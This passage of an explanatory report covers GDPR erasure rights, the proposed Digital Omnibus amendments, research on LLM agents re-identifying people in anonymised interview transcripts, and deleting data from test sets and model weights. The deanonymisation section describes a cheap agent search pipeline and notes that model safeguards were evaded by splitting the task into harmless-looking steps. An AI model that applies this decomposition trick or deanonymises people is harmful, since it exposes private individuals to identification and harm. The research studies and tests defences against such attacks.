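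Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it, when they withdraw the consent the company relied on, or when they successfully object to its use. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims. Under Article 19, the company must also tell anyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

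If the shop uses Claude through a commercial plan, the shop is the "controller", which decides how the data is used, and Anthropic is a "processor" acting on the shop's behalf. The shop is therefore mainly responsible for answering the customer's request.

### The proposed changes

These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament before the amendments can become law. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text.

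The Council's draft adds Article 88bis, which says companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many companies, including GitHub, already rely on that ground, but its use for AI training has been legally disputed. The draft also covers sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in training data by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

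The Austrian privacy group noyb says in its statement *AI* that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, even data about people who have never used an AI company's products. The group also points out that the safeguards the article mentions, including the right to object, would apply even without the article. On KIberblick's narrower reading of the draft, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because that test is part of legitimate interest.

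KIberblick's reading seems closer to the legal basis the article names, but noyb's concern is partly justified in practice. If the law describes AI training as a legitimate interest, a company has less to prove, and the neighbour can't object to a use they have never heard of. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, notes that under the Commission's version, companies relying on legitimate interest would still have to be transparent, show that the data is necessary and keep it to a minimum.

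The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would no longer be personal for a company without the means to identify the people behind it. The Council rejected the new definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But according to KIberblick, part of the idea returns in a new Article 25a. Pseudonymised data wouldn't count as personal for a third party that can't identify anyone from it, but would count again if that party passed it to someone who can.

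Much would then depend on who can identify a person from a text without names. The GDPR's existing test, in Recital 26, covers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time required, and language models have reduced both.

### Naming people in anonymised transcripts

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify participants from the 125 interviews with scientists.

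A language model first picked out 24 interviews that discussed published work. An agent with web search then looked for publications that matched each description and rated its confidence in every candidate. Li repeated the search until it produced no new matches with "very high" confidence. Seven interviews had such matches. Li checked each by hand, comparing methods, results, timelines and team make-up, and confirmed six. The seventh interview described a project that was apparently still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by much the same authors.

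Li linked six of the 24 interviews (25 percent), or about 5 percent of all 125, to specific publications. With so few cases, the underlying rate for interviews of this kind could be anywhere from about 12 to 45 percent. A paper with several authors only narrows down who the speaker was, but some of the matches were theses or dissertations, which have a single author. Li had no list of true identities to check the matches against, so they rest on Li's judgement.

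The low cost is the more worrying result. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50, so all 24 cost under $12. Li also got around the models' safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps, such as finding a paper that fits a description. Some participants had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills, so being identified could harm them.

Li reported this to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data and asking for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January. Li points out that the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally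 attributed" to them. Participants may have agreed to publication without realising how easily someone could identify them.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. They also cite another team that identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection. Because nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities, Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They had a model write interviews based on the public details of 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity and linked to pages about themselves, and they removed direct identifiers such as names. The five best attackers, each a language model with web search, named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews.

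They tested several defences on 143 of these interviews with 12 attackers:

| Treatment of the text | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| No further treatment | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking followed by paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

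The starting figure is high because the researchers chose interviews that at least one attacker had already solved. Within this group, masking, the usual form of de-identification, left 85.3 percent identifiable by at least one attacker. Using false details still left 69 percent identifiable, partly because some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. The clues are often ordinary phrases, such as a job, a project and a period of time, and masking software doesn't detect that the combination identifies someone.

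Everyone in the test had described themselves in public, so these rates would be lower for most people. A customer who wants $54 back for a kettle has probably left nothing online that matches the complaint. Developers may be easier to trace, because GitHub collects file names, comments and code, which a search could match to similar code the same developer has published. Neither paper tested this.

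Stronger de-identification also damages the data. Replacing real details with false ones works poorly in an evaluation case unless the replacements are consistent. If software changed the kettle's price to $52 in the order but left the expected refund at $54, every correct agent would fail the test. OpenAI suspected a related problem in its replays, where altered details may have looked like fabricated facts.

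These results mean that, under the proposed Article 25a, a company can't judge pseudonymised traces only by whether it holds the list of names. Its ability to identify people also depends on the search tools available to it, which keep improving. Li notes that more participants will become identifiable as papers under review are published.

### Deleting one person's data

If de-identification fails, or a customer simply changes their mind, the company may have to remove their data from whatever it has made from the trace. How hard this is depends on the product:

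| Product | Where the data is | How to remove it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | In particular cases | Delete those cases from every version | Exported copies and backups |
| Skill | In a quoted detail or a rule drawn from the trace | Rewrite the skill from the remaining traces | Copies already installed elsewhere |
| Trained weights | Spread across the model | Retrain without the trace | Anything the model learned, if the company doesn't retrain |

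Test sets are the simplest to delete from, as long as each case records which trace it came from. Deleting one case from a set of 200 changes an agent's pass rate by at most about half a percentage point. The team then has to rescore the old agent, as it would after any change to the set. If the team keeps numbered versions of the set, the work takes longer because the case may be in several of them.

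A skill may contain nothing personal once placeholders have replaced the details. For example, a rule to refund the delivery charge on damaged goods doesn't identify the customer whose complaint led to it, so the law may not require its deletion. But a team still has to know which skills to check. Zep's citations show this within its own service, while a team that pasted lessons into a text file would have to search by hand.

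A model's weights contain no separate row or sentence that someone could delete. Models retain facts about people, although, as Anthropic says, they don't store text like a database. In Wen and Li's test, three models identified 15 to 28 percent of the people from what they had learned in training, without searching the web. These people had a public presence, so the models may have seen the same facts many times. A single private trace would usually have a much weaker effect on the model.

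The sure way to remove a trace's influence is to train again without it. Saving copies of the model during training reduces the work, because the company can restart from the last copy made before the model saw the trace. If the model sees each trace once, at a random point, this still means repeating half the training on average. Requests that arrive together are worse, because the earliest trace decides where to restart. For m requests, the average share to repeat is

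m / (m + 1)

or 90 percent for nine requests. For a large model, few companies would do this for one customer's complaint.

In practice, companies mostly promise to leave deleted data out of future training. Anthropic makes this promise for deleted chats, but warns that people's rights over its training data are limited and that acting on their requests can be complex. The Council's proposal for sensitive data would similarly allow companies to block outputs if they can't delete the data.

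Frequent retraining on live reactions makes removal even harder. At Cursor's pace, a removal request that arrives after 30 days could come 120 versions later. Going back to the version before the trace and repeating the later updates without it wouldn't fully undo its influence, because users' later reactions were to models already trained on it.
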